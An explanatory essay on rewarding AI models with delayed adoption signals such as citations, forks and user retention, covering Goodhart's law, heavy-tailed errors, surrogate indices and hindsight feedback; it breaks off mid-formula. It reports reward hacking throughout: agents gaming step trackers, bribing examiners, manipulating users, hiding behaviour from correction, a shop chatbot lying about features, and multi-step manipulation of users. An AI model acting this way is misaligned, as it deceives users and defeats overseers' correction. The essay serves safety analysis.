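# Training AI on delayed adoption signals: citations, forks and user retention as rewards

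## Adoption signals and the case for training on them

An adoption signal is a record that people took up a piece of work. Examples include scientists citing a paper, programmers copying a software project to build on it, and customers returning to a service they tried last month. Universities, investors and companies have long used such records to judge people and products. Some AI developers now use them to train models, and some researchers propose to go much further. These signals are attractive because much of what people want from AI has no answer key, but a model rewarded for being taken up may learn to be popular or persuasive without becoming more useful.

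### Rewards and reward models

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces an output, a rule assigns it a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. In one common version, the model writes several answers to the same request, and the procedure makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The procedure works the same way whatever the reward measures, so if the reward tracks the wrong thing, the model will get better at the wrong thing.

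Rewards are easy to compute in mathematics and programming. A computer can compare an answer with the known solution, check a formal proof line by line, or run code against unit tests, which are small checks that a program returns what it should. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most setups of this kind need nothing beyond such checks to produce a reward.

A research idea, an essay or the design of an app has no such check. Competent reviewers disagree about them, and sometimes all the reviewers are wrong. The usual substitute is a reward model, which is trained on people's comparisons of pairs of outputs to predict which one they will prefer. Its predictions then serve as the reward. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use citations instead, arguing that hired raters are expensive and that the preferences of individual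 raters do not amount to the verdict of a community.

### Four signals

Four adoption signals recur in work on the subject.

| Signal | What it records | Who produces it | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | A later paper refers to an earlier one | Authors of later papers | Months for the first, years for a telling count |
| Fork | Someone copies a software project in order to change it or build on it | Programmers | Days to years after release |
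| Retention | The share of users who return within a stated period | Users, mostly without thinking of it as feedback | The length of the period, often weeks |
| Edit persistence | A model's code stays in the user's codebase | Programmers who keep, rewrite or delete it | Hours to weeks |

Unlike a thumbs-up or a click, adoption signals arrive days to years after the output, which makes them delayed signals. Turning any of the four into a reward requires further choices. Old papers have had more time to collect citations than new ones, and some fields cite more than others, so Tong and colleagues compare only papers from the same field and year. Their ideal measure is a paper's expected citations summed over all future years, but in practice they cut the sum off at a finite date.

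For code, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, define survival as a fraction:

$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{lines from this piece of work that remain in the final merged change}}{\text{all lines that this piece of work added or modified}}$$

If a coding agent writes 100 lines and 60 are still there when the programmer merges the change into the main project, survival is 0.6. The measurement stops at the merge, so code that a colleague removes a week later still counts as having survived.

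### Why train on them

One argument for training on adoption signals is that they are plentiful. Tong and colleagues drew 720,341 labelled pairs from 2.1 million papers, using citation counts instead of raters. But these signals can still be scarce where a developer needs them. Only 4% of the 151,837 pieces of work in Wang and colleagues' records of real sessions with coding agents had a survival label, because most could not be traced with confidence to particular code changes.

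Another argument is that adopters have something to lose. A hired rater who prefers the worse of two answers loses nothing, whereas a programmer who keeps bad code has to maintain it, and a scientist who builds on a false result may waste a year. Tong and colleagues invoke David Hume's idea that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. The argument about losses seems strongest for code that people go on to use. It is weaker for citations, which may require only a line in a bibliography, and for return visits, which take only time.

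Adoption signals can also reflect what people learn after they first see the work. Wang and colleagues point out that ratings can reflect surface impressions or accidental clicks, and bugs often turn up only afterwards. Their experiments suggest that adoption records hold information that tests lack. They trained models to predict success on benchmark tasks, where success means passing unit tests. When these models were used to predict outcomes in real sessions, they scored between 0.45 and 0.48, where 0.5 is chance. Some of that failure may come from the difference between benchmark tasks and real sessions. The extra information also need not be about quality, since a user may throw away correct code because the plan changed.

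### Silver and Sutton's proposal

Silver and Sutton (2025) make the broadest case for such rewards in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert scores a model's advice before anyone has acted on it. A model trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton would instead use grounded rewards, which are signals that arise from the environment once the advice has had its effect. A health assistant's reward might combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's might be exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting whether they liked a cake they baked on the model's advice.

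Proposed reward signals range from energy consumption and error rates to profit, sales, visits and likes. A visit or a like is a human decision, which the system can influence, whereas the strength of a new alloy does not depend on what anyone thinks of the system that designed it.

Silver and Sutton propose a reward that can change over time, rather than a single fixed signal. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and produce a reward suited to the user's goal. If the goal were "Improve my fitness", the reward might be a function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's reported satisfaction would then adjust that function over time, so that a little human feedback guides a great deal of automatic learning.

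They concede that agents which pursue goals over months give people fewer chances to intervene, but offer three counterpoints. An agent that learns from experience can notice that its behaviour is causing distress and change course. People can correct a badly chosen reward step by step, for example before an agent told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. Real-world experience also takes time (a drug trial cannot finish overnight), which may slow any runaway self-improvement. They add that none of this guarantees perfect alignment between what the agent pursues and what people want.

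### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on such agents, replied in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025) that the plan would fail. His argument starts from reward hacking, in which a system earns reward for behaviour its programmers did not want. An agent rewarded for steps counted by a wearable tracker can strap the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for a Spanish exam result can bribe or threaten the examiner. Byrnes argues that adding the user's satisfaction to the reward does not help, because the agent can pressure or manipulate the user into reporting it.

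Byrnes also considers a system that adapts its reward by choosing from possible mixtures of a hundred signals. He argues that a clever method of choosing doesn't help if every mixture leads a powerful agent to dangerous behaviour, and he calls the space of mixtures a "100-dimensional snake pit". He doesn't trust correction by trial and error either. Developers today switch off a misbehaving agent, edit the reward and try again. Byrnes agrees that this works for now, but he expects it to stop working once agents plan well enough to foresee the correction and avoid it, for instance by hiding what they are doing.

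The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether people will still be able to notice and change a bad reward when it matters. Byrnes's catastrophic conclusion is about future agents. He thinks the apparent niceness of language models is, with caveats, some real evidence about them, since they take most of their behaviour from human text. But part of his argument applies even without a superhuman planner. A satisfaction report is another signal the system can influence, so using it to correct the other signals leaves the same weakness in place. Silver and Sutton count slowness as a safety benefit, but slow feedback also delays the discovery that a reward was wrong.

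The proposal has since attracted investment. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence Adds Six "Cofounders"* that Silver's new company, which aims to reach superintelligence with the methods behind game-playing AI, was valued at $5 billion. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

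### Delayed outcomes that are not popularity

Byrnes's examples all involve a measurement within the agent's reach. Some delayed outcomes lie outside it. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model to forecast events in politics, economics and business. The model saw only news from before a cutoff date and gave a probability $p$ that some event would happen. A separate model, which had later news but never saw the forecast, established whether it did ($y=1$) or did not ($y=0$). The reward was

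$$y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

A forecast of 90% receives a reward of about −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it does not. When the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has the highest expected reward, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected reward.

Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 questions about events days to weeks after each question's cutoff. On 293 separate questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's average squared error fell from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, but without this training, scored 0.211.

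Like a retention figure, this reward depends on later events, but no audience decides it, so the model cannot raise its score by pleasing anyone. Delay and popularity are separate properties of a reward, and evidence that one is harmless does not show that the other is. They were especially easy to separate here because the events were over before training took place, so the model's forecasts could not influence them. In deployment, a widely read forecast that a bank will fail could help cause the failure, and Turtel and colleagues did not test their method under those conditions. The method is also hard to extend to essays or app designs, which seldom make predictions that can be checked against later events.

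### Three ways to train on a signal that comes late

A developer who wants a model to earn citations or return visits learns the results too late for them to be of much use. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) addresses this delay at the audio service Spotify, where the aim was to recommend podcasts that people would keep listening to over the following 60 days.

The developer can train on the delayed signal itself by releasing the output, waiting, and rewarding the model according to what happened. This keeps the reward close to the goal, but a recommender that waits 60 days makes a vast number of choices in the meantime without learning from them. Citations could take so long to arrive that the model is no longer in use.

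A quicker design is to train on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, and to use the delayed signal only to check whether the proxy is still a good guide. Doctors also use a proxy when they judge a heart treatment by its effect on cholesterol. For a podcast, the proxy might be listening in the first few days, and for code, whether the user accepts an edit. For example, *Real-time RL for Composer*, from the programming-tool company Cursor, describes a training cycle of about five hours. Edit persistence is among the results Cursor checks in trials with users.

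The remaining design avoids the wait by predicting the delayed signal. The developer trains a reward model on old cases in which the signal has already arrived, then uses the model's predictions as the reward. Tong and colleagues do this with citations. They train one model to predict which of two papers was cited more, then reward a second model for proposing research ideas that the first scores highly.

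Training forms a closed loop when the model's released outputs produce the signals it is next trained on. This happens when the developer waits for the delayed signal on those outputs or collects a quicker substitute from live users. A predictor built from old records can score new ideas without anyone having to publish or cite them, so using one creates a loop only if the developer also releases the outputs and retrains the predictor on their reception.

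Spotify's method uses a statistical model fitted to past listening to estimate a new show's 60-day result, then updates the estimate and its uncertainty as each day's listening data comes in. The gain depends on how well early listening predicts the final result. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the method did better than either waiting or relying on short-term proxies, and Spotify put it into production. Two features of the case may not carry over to models that write papers or code. A recommender chooses among shows that other people made, so it cannot learn to make shows that attract listeners in the first week and then lose them. The mathematical analysis also assumes that one user's response does not depend on what other users received, which rules out popularity that spreads from person to person.

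If a model games a citation predictor, the problem may be the predictor rather than citations themselves. Even an accurate predictor does not show whether citations track good science.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once authorities use them for control. The usual wording today is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. For example, suppose a score is the sum of true value and an unrelated error, both following bell curves of equal width. Among outputs picked for very high scores, on average half of the excess over the mean is error. Training can make this worse because it also teaches the model to favour outputs with larger errors. Past some point the true value may stop rising or fall, which is called overoptimisation. *TIGER* (2026), a method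 for generating research ideas to one scientist's taste, adds separate quality checks because the reward model's scores can rise while the scientist likes the ideas no better.

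## Theory: what is rewarded when popularity is rewarded

Some of the gap between how widely people adopt an output and how good it is comes from luck. Much of the rest comes from exposure, meaning how many people see the output regardless of its quality. It helps to treat exposure separately from luck because a model can learn to produce only exposure.

### Quality, exposure and noise

The number of people who adopt an output is the number who see it multiplied by the share of those people who take it up. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, which suggests a simple formula:

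$$\log(\text{adoption}) = 0.4\,q + 0.9\,x + 0.17\,e$$

Here $q$ is quality, $x$ is exposure and $e$ is everything else. The three are independent and normally distributed, and each is measured in standard deviations from its average. The weights are illustrative. They give log adoption a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.4 with quality.

Suppose a developer keeps the 1% of outputs with the most adoption. These average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in adoption and 2.40 in exposure, but only 0.4 × 2.67 = 1.07 in quality. Selecting directly on quality would have given an average quality of 2.67. An output with a quality of 1.07 is still better than about 86% of all outputs, so even a weak signal helps in choosing among finished works. Stricter selection on adoption is a poor way to close the gap, because the developer would have to keep about one output in 28 billion to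 reach an average quality of 2.67.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this selection for error the regressional form of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats this form as the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score. In the example, the developer would multiply every score by 0.4. This stops the developer from overrating the winners but doesn't change which outputs win. Discounting changes the choice only when the developer knows that some scores are less reliable than others.

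### When the model can choose its effort

Selection takes the outputs as given, whereas training changes them. Suppose a model can put effort into quality, $q$, or into promotion, $m$, such as catchy titles, fashionable topics and prompts to share. The reward is $0.4q + 0.9m$, and the budget is $q^2 + m^2 = 1$, so each further unit of either costs more than the last. The reward is highest when the two efforts stand in the same ratio as their weights:

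$$q = \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{0.4^2+0.9^2}} \approx 0.41, \qquad m = \frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.4^2+0.9^2}} \approx 0.91$$

| Use of the budget | Quality | Promotion | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on quality | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Equal split | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Highest reward | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Whether this training does harm depends on where the model starts and on the shape of the budget. A model that began with the equal split would lose about 40% of its quality while its reward rose by 7%, which is overoptimisation. A model that began with little quality or promotion would improve. If quality and promotion traded off one for one ($q + m = 1$), the policy with the highest reward would be all promotion and no quality.

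A high correlation between adoption and quality in old records gives less protection than one might expect. Suppose past authors all promoted their work about equally, so that exposure varied only a tenth as much as quality. Adoption and quality would then correlate at about 0.90 in the records. But the weights in the reward would be unchanged, and a model free to vary its promotion would still end up at a quality of 0.41. The correlation measures how well the signal sorts existing work, while a model's response to the reward depends on how much reward each kind of effort brings and the resources it takes.

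Manheim and Garrabrant's other three forms of Goodhart's law describe how a relationship found in the records can stop holding. In the causal form, someone acts on the measure by a route that bypasses the goal, as promotion does here. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so longer answers may be better on average, but a model rewarded for length can add words without adding information. In the extremal form, optimisation reaches outputs unlike any in the records, where the old relationship may not hold. The adversarial form involves another party with its own goals, such as a seller of fake downloads. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought the models in their experiments were too weak to manipulate the measure deliberately, and warned that their results might not extend to models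 that could.

Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure, in favour of the basic skills they do measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shows when the critics are right. For example, a builder divides time between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and attention to detail, which the homeowner cannot. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality. Any bonus would draw all the builder's time to punctuality, whereas under a fixed fee the builder will still do a reasonable amount of work and divide it as the homeowner asks.

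The equivalent for an AI developer would be to leave adoption out of the reward. The argument depends on the builder doing decent work without a bonus. A language model may meet that condition when it already writes competently from imitating people. It is less likely to meet it when the developer wants skills the model does not yet have, because the model may never acquire them without some reward.

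Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe cases where a bonus for the measurable task improves both tasks, because effort on it makes the unmeasured one easier. This may sometimes be true of code, if writing it clearly enough that programmers keep it also makes errors easier to avoid. They recommend grouping the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and they treat limits on what a worker may do as a substitute for incentives. A developer could apply both ideas by letting a model write articles while a separate process, outside the model's control, sets the headlines, notifications and placement.

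Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry the multitask result over to AI. They assume that a model has limited effort to spend and that its evaluation covers only some of the qualities its designer cares about. They prove that the model puts less effort into the uncovered qualities than the designer would want. This compares the trained model with an ideal one, not with the model before training, so it is compatible with training that improves every quality. They also define an index of how strongly each quality's pull on the model compares with its true importance:

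$$D_i = \frac{\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i}{w_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the weight of quality $i$ in the evaluation (zero if it is uncovered), $w_i is its weight in the designer's goal, and $\lambda$ is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than that goal, drives the model. If all the qualities are equally hard to produce, an index above 1 predicts too much effort on quality $i$. Wang and Huang argue that developers can calculate the index before release, because they can inspect a reward model's sensitivities directly. But they would need to estimate $w_i$ from expert judgement or user studies, and a developer with good estimates would have less need of adoption signals.

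Adoption can cover more qualities than a designed test, because users may leave over a fault that no evaluator thought to list. But it does not reflect faults that users never notice or never trace to their source, such as a security hole in code that otherwise works.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers often try to limit reward hacking by penalising a model for drifting from its original behaviour. Training then maximises

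$$\text{average reward} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{trained model}\,\|\,\text{original model}),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the two models' outputs differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that a model which stays close to the original cannot exploit errors in the reward very far.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this hope can fail when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. If true value does not have such a tail, a trained model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no drift from the original model and practically no more value.

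Such a model behaves like the original nearly all the time but occasionally produces an output with an enormous score. Suppose the original model's chance of scoring above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so that it scores above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A trained model that does so once in a thousand outputs raises its average reward by more than 1, with a KL divergence from the original of only about 0.013. If it instead scores above a million once in a million outputs, the gain is the same and the divergence falls to about 0.00003. When scores follow a bell curve, however, raising the average by one standard deviation requires a divergence of at least 0.5.

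The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training would produce them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and drift are more likely to grow together, in which case value might grow too. But they expect the common practice of holding drift near a fixed level to leave value close to where it started. They also examined two openly available reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. They searched for token sequences that one of the models would score too highly and found little worth exploiting. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added 0.026 to the average reward at a divergence of 13.35.

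Those reward models predicted human preferences. Citations and stars (public bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub) have much heavier tails than those models' scores. In the formula above, log adoption follows a bell curve, so adoption itself follows a lognormal distribution, which Kwa and colleagues class as heavy-tailed. If the natural logarithm of adoption has a standard deviation of 1.5, the top 1% of outputs collect about a fifth of all adoptions. A developer who used raw counts as the reward would therefore have reason to worry.

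Heavy-tailed counts alone do not meet the conditions of the proof, which concerns errors on the original model's own outputs. Those outputs might never attract the extraordinary attention that a few human papers do. An enormous count may also partly reflect real value, because a few papers or programs may be a thousand times as valuable as the typical one. A citation predictor's scores can have light tails even if the counts behind them have heavy ones.

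Ranks and pairwise comparisons remove the heavy tail. If the reward is an output's percentile, or whether it beat another output, no single success can earn more than 1. Tong and colleagues use citation labels of this kind. A predictor trained on such labels can still produce unbounded scores, so a developer would need to bound them or check whether their tail is heavy. The bound also has to apply to each output's reward, because Kwa and colleagues note that bounding only the average does not solve the problem.

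Ranking does not reduce the incentive to promote outputs. An increasing transformation of the reward keeps the outputs in the same order, so the top 1% by adoption still have an average quality of 1.07. The best split of effort is still 0.41 and 0.91, because whatever raised the count also raises the rank. Ranking also discards information about the size of differences in adoption. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which has no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses if its developer caps the reward. A citation model rewarded by percentile would likewise have little incentive to prefer a paper that founds a field to one that is merely among the year's best.

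Light-tailed errors are not enough to ensure safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of value, value can rise without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. Without independence, the proof no longer applies. They suggest this is probably why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw value fall under heavy optimisation. Errors in adoption signals seem unlikely to be independent of value, since a sensational claim may attract attention partly because it is wrong.

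El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers if the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that error and goal are independent. When both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, selecting harder on the measure still raises the goal. They also constructed a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and selection drives the goal towards its minimum. Nobody can tell which case applies from the shape of the citation distribution alone, because the answer depends on what the most popular outputs are like.

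### Noise and credit assignment

Retention raises a different difficulty. It has no heavy tail, because each user either returns or does not, but a single improvement usually changes it very little. Suppose 30% of users return within a month, and a developer wants to know whether a new version changes that by half a percentage point. The standard calculation allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The number of users needed for each version is

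$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{0.005^2} \approx 134{,}000.$$

The number of users needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of the effect's size. Detecting a change in style that moved retention by 0.05 percentage points would take over 13 million users per version.

Training has to determine which of a model's many actions earned the reward, not just whether a whole version did well. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Over a month, a user may read a hundred answers, see a price rise and try a competitor, but the reward records only whether the user returned. A developer can give every answer in that month the same credit and rely on averages, since helpful answers should appear slightly more often among users who return. This method doesn't need to establish the effect of each answer, but the same kind of noise determines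 how many users are needed before training adjusts the model in the right direction.

Proxies are appealing largely because they give results sooner and with fewer users. If the same new version raised the share of users who accept an edit from 30% to 32%, a test would need only about 8,400 users per version and would give a result within days. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) describes how companies rely on short-term measures in A/B tests, which are randomised trials of two versions of a product, because many tests detect no change in the long-term measure. However, *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that the more sensitive a proxy is in the short term, the less well it detects movements in the long-term measure.

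Past experiments can also make a proxy look better than it is. If one group in a trial happens to have keener users, both its first-week activity and its later retention will be high, whatever the product change did. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) compares short-term and long-term results across 554 A/B tests and finds that their noise is correlated in this way. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) suggest reshuffling the users at random, so that no real effect remains, and checking whether the proxy still appears to predict the outcome, as it often will. Larger experiments reduce the bias, as does estimating the relationship from separate halves of each experiment.

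### Surrogate indices

Statisticians have a more careful way to use early results. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term outcomes into one prediction of the long-term outcome. For retention, a developer would start with old records that contain both users' first-week behaviour, $S$, and whether they were still active months later, $Y$. From these the developer estimates the chance of staying for each pattern of early behaviour:

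$$\mu(s) = E[\,Y \mid S = s\,]$$

The developer then runs a short experiment, calculates $\mu$ for every user in it, and compares the averages for the new and old versions. The difference estimates the long-term effect without the wait.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness requires that users who got the new version differ systematically from the others only in ways the analysis adjusts for, which random assignment ensures. Surrogacy requires that the new version affects long-term retention only through the short-term outcomes in the index. Comparability requires that the link between early behaviour and later retention is the same in the experiment as in the old records. Athey and colleagues show that researchers cannot check these assumptions from the data without long-term results from the experiment itself.

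They tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. At one site, an index built from the first six quarters came close to the programme's long-term effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement. However, smaller errors come partly from the method's assumptions. Sigerson and colleagues, who gathered the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, warn that the confidence intervals can be too narrow because they leave out the risk that the assumptions are false.

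*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days in 200 A/B tests of personalisation algorithms at Netflix. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant either way. Of the changes that the 14-day index would have launched, 79% were clear successes at 63 days, and the index found 65% of all such successes. It never recommended a change that proved significantly harmful. Netflix has since adopted a proxy learned from 123 past tests, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025).

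This is good evidence for using a surrogate to decide which changes to launch, but weaker evidence for using it as a training reward. Netflix, like Spotify, was choosing among options that people had made. Training searches far more widely and favours whatever raises the index, including outputs that raise it in ways absent from the historical data. Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them often bought the product. Clickbait attracts clicks from people who aren't interested in the product, so an index based on clicks alone will overestimate sales. Adding time spent on the seller's website reduces the error, but a model rewarded on both measures could learn to raise both without increasing sales.

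Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar failure that can happen without AI. A team finds that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity rises, but it no longer predicts day-60 activity as it did before. The experts thought it rare for a short-term gain to become a long-term loss, although they named content quality as an exception. Facebook, for instance, stopped using some of its quality signals, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. A developer who trained a model on the one-month result would have rewarded changes that reduced activity in the long run. The experts mainly recommended continuing to run some long experiments, because nothing else can show whether a surrogate still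 works.

### Random exposure

Surrogate indices deal with delay but don't solve the exposure problem. To separate exposure from quality, a developer can show each output to the same number of randomly chosen people and use the share who adopt it as the reward. This removes the variation in $x$ from the formula and raises the correlation between adoption and quality from 0.4 to about 0.92. The most adopted 1% of outputs would then average 2.45 standard deviations above the mean in quality instead of 1.07.

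The effect of random exposure on training depends on how promotion works. If promotion only brings an output to more people, random exposure stops it from raising the reward, and all the effort goes into quality. But a catchy title also persuades people who have already been shown the output. Suppose that promotion's weight of 0.9 is made up of 0.6 for reach and 0.3 for persuasion. Random exposure then leaves a reward of $0.4q + 0.3m$, which is highest at a quality of 0.8 and a promotion of 0.6. Quality is nearly twice what it was under the uncorrected reward, but the model still puts over a third of its effort into persuasion.

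Randomisation makes the groups comparable, so it satisfies unconfoundedness by design, but the correction needs further assumptions. As in the analysis of Spotify's method, one person's decision must not depend on what others saw or adopted. The people in the lottery must also resemble those the developer cares about. A random sample of programmers may ignore a niche tool that fifty specialists would find indispensable. Each output also needs enough viewers to measure its adoption rate reliably, and many of those viewers will see poor work that they would not have seen under a normal ranking.

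A company that controls its own recommendations can meet these conditions at least roughly. Meeting them is much harder for citations. A search service could randomise which papers it displays, but nobody can randomise which scientists hear about a result from colleagues. Even perfect randomisation measures only whether people adopt what they are shown, and it does not protect against a model that gradually changes what they want.

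## Theory: does waiting for outcomes remove the incentive to manipulate?

Showing outputs to randomly chosen people doesn't stop a model from persuading them. Delay might counter some of that persuasion, because people who believe a false promise today may discover the truth by next month. But a longer wait can also give a model more time to influence people, and theorists disagree about which effect matters more.

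### Hindsight feedback

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the best argument for delay. The value of advice depends on what the user does with it and how that turns out. A user who rates advice immediately has to guess the outcome, and the adviser can influence the guess. Hindsight feedback avoids this problem because the evaluator gives it after seeing the outcome.

They write the difference as two expected values. Let $s$ be the true state of the world, such as which televisions have which features, and let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation. $U(s,z)$ is the value of what the user then does, judged by the user's own fixed preferences.

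$$V_{\text{foresight}} = E_{s\sim b(z)}[\,U(s,z)\,], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s\sim P}[\,U(s,z)\,]$$

The foresight value averages over the user's beliefs, $b(z)$, which depend on what the AI said. The hindsight value averages over $P$, the probabilities a world model assigns to outcomes without taking the conversation as input. The user's state of mind still affects the hindsight value because it determines what the user buys, but it doesn't affect the estimate of how good the purchase is.

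Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A chatbot claims that one of the shop's televisions has it, and the customer is 90% sure the claim is true. If a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, buying it has a foresight value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and a hindsight value of −1. An honest chatbot makes no sale and scores 0 either way, so lying scores higher than honesty under immediate feedback but lower under hindsight feedback.

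Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer, played by a larger language model, had to ask about them. They defined the customer's true utility as

$$U=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the customer bought nothing}\\ -1 & \text{if the product lacked the required feature}\\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if the product was suitable.}\end{cases}$$

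A customer who paid \$1,500 when a suitable television cost \$1,000 would score 0.67. The larger model also simulated the outcome and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 training comparisons. One chatbot learned from comparisons made straight after the conversation, and another from comparisons made once the customer knew more about how the purchase had turned out, such as whether the product met the requirement.

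With immediate feedback, the average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility both rose during training, to 0.41 and 0.18. A developer who compared only the final ratings would have picked the harmful chatbot. The simulation did not have to be very accurate, since utility still reached 0.12 when the chatbot's own smaller model predicted the outcomes.

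In another study, 200 people shopped with chatbots trained in these two ways. Each person received a product requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. After that, participants rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
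|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome, people liked the two chatbots about equally, so their ratings did not show that one was misleading them. This is good evidence that hindsight helps when a single disclosure settles the matter, but weaker evidence about training on people's own hindsight, because the participants only tried finished chatbots and a language model supplied all the training feedback.

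Liang and colleagues also prove that more hindsight brings an evaluator's comparisons closer to those of someone who has seen every consequence. Suppose each further step into the future counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and rewards vary within a range $R$. After $N$ steps, the consequences still unseen can change the comparison by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}R}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, this limit falls from 9 with no hindsight to 1.1 with 20 steps of hindsight and 0.05 with 50. The proof assumes that the evaluator's preferences don't change.

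### When readers produce the signal

A simulated television has 8K resolution or it doesn't, whatever the chatbot told the customer. Liang and colleagues rely on this independence when they argue that the chatbot has no reason to distort the simulated outcome. Citations and return visits lack it, because the people who produce them have read the output. (Even in the simulated shop the evaluator saw the conversation as well as the outcome, so a chatbot might have earned a little extra by being charming about a bad purchase.)

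Scientists can believe an exaggerated claim and cite the paper without testing it. Suppose exaggerating gains a paper 10 citations, but the paper loses 40 if the exaggeration is exposed before the count. A model rewarded for citations then gains on average from exaggerating whenever the chance of exposure is below 25%. A longer wait helps only if it raises that chance. If nobody tries to replicate the work, waiting ten years gives no more protection than waiting ten days, and the extra citations keep accumulating.

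Code that users keep is closer to the television example. A faulty program crashes no matter how persuasively the model described it, and a programmer who has used it for a month has had some chance to see it fail. How well return visits reflect the quality of advice depends on the subject. A user who follows a bad restaurant recommendation finds out the same evening, but may not learn for years, if ever, that flattering career advice was mistaken.

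### Plans that take several steps

A delayed reward can also give credit to a whole series of actions. A chatbot rewarded when a user is still active after a month might spend three weeks discouraging them from asking friends for advice. No single message would bring the user back, but together they might. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, where at least two steps are necessary together and neither is enough alone. The paper argues that this can be much harder to detect than a single bad action, partly because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones.

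Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the reward for that action plus the rewards expected later:

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose to maximise only

$$r_i + a_i,$$

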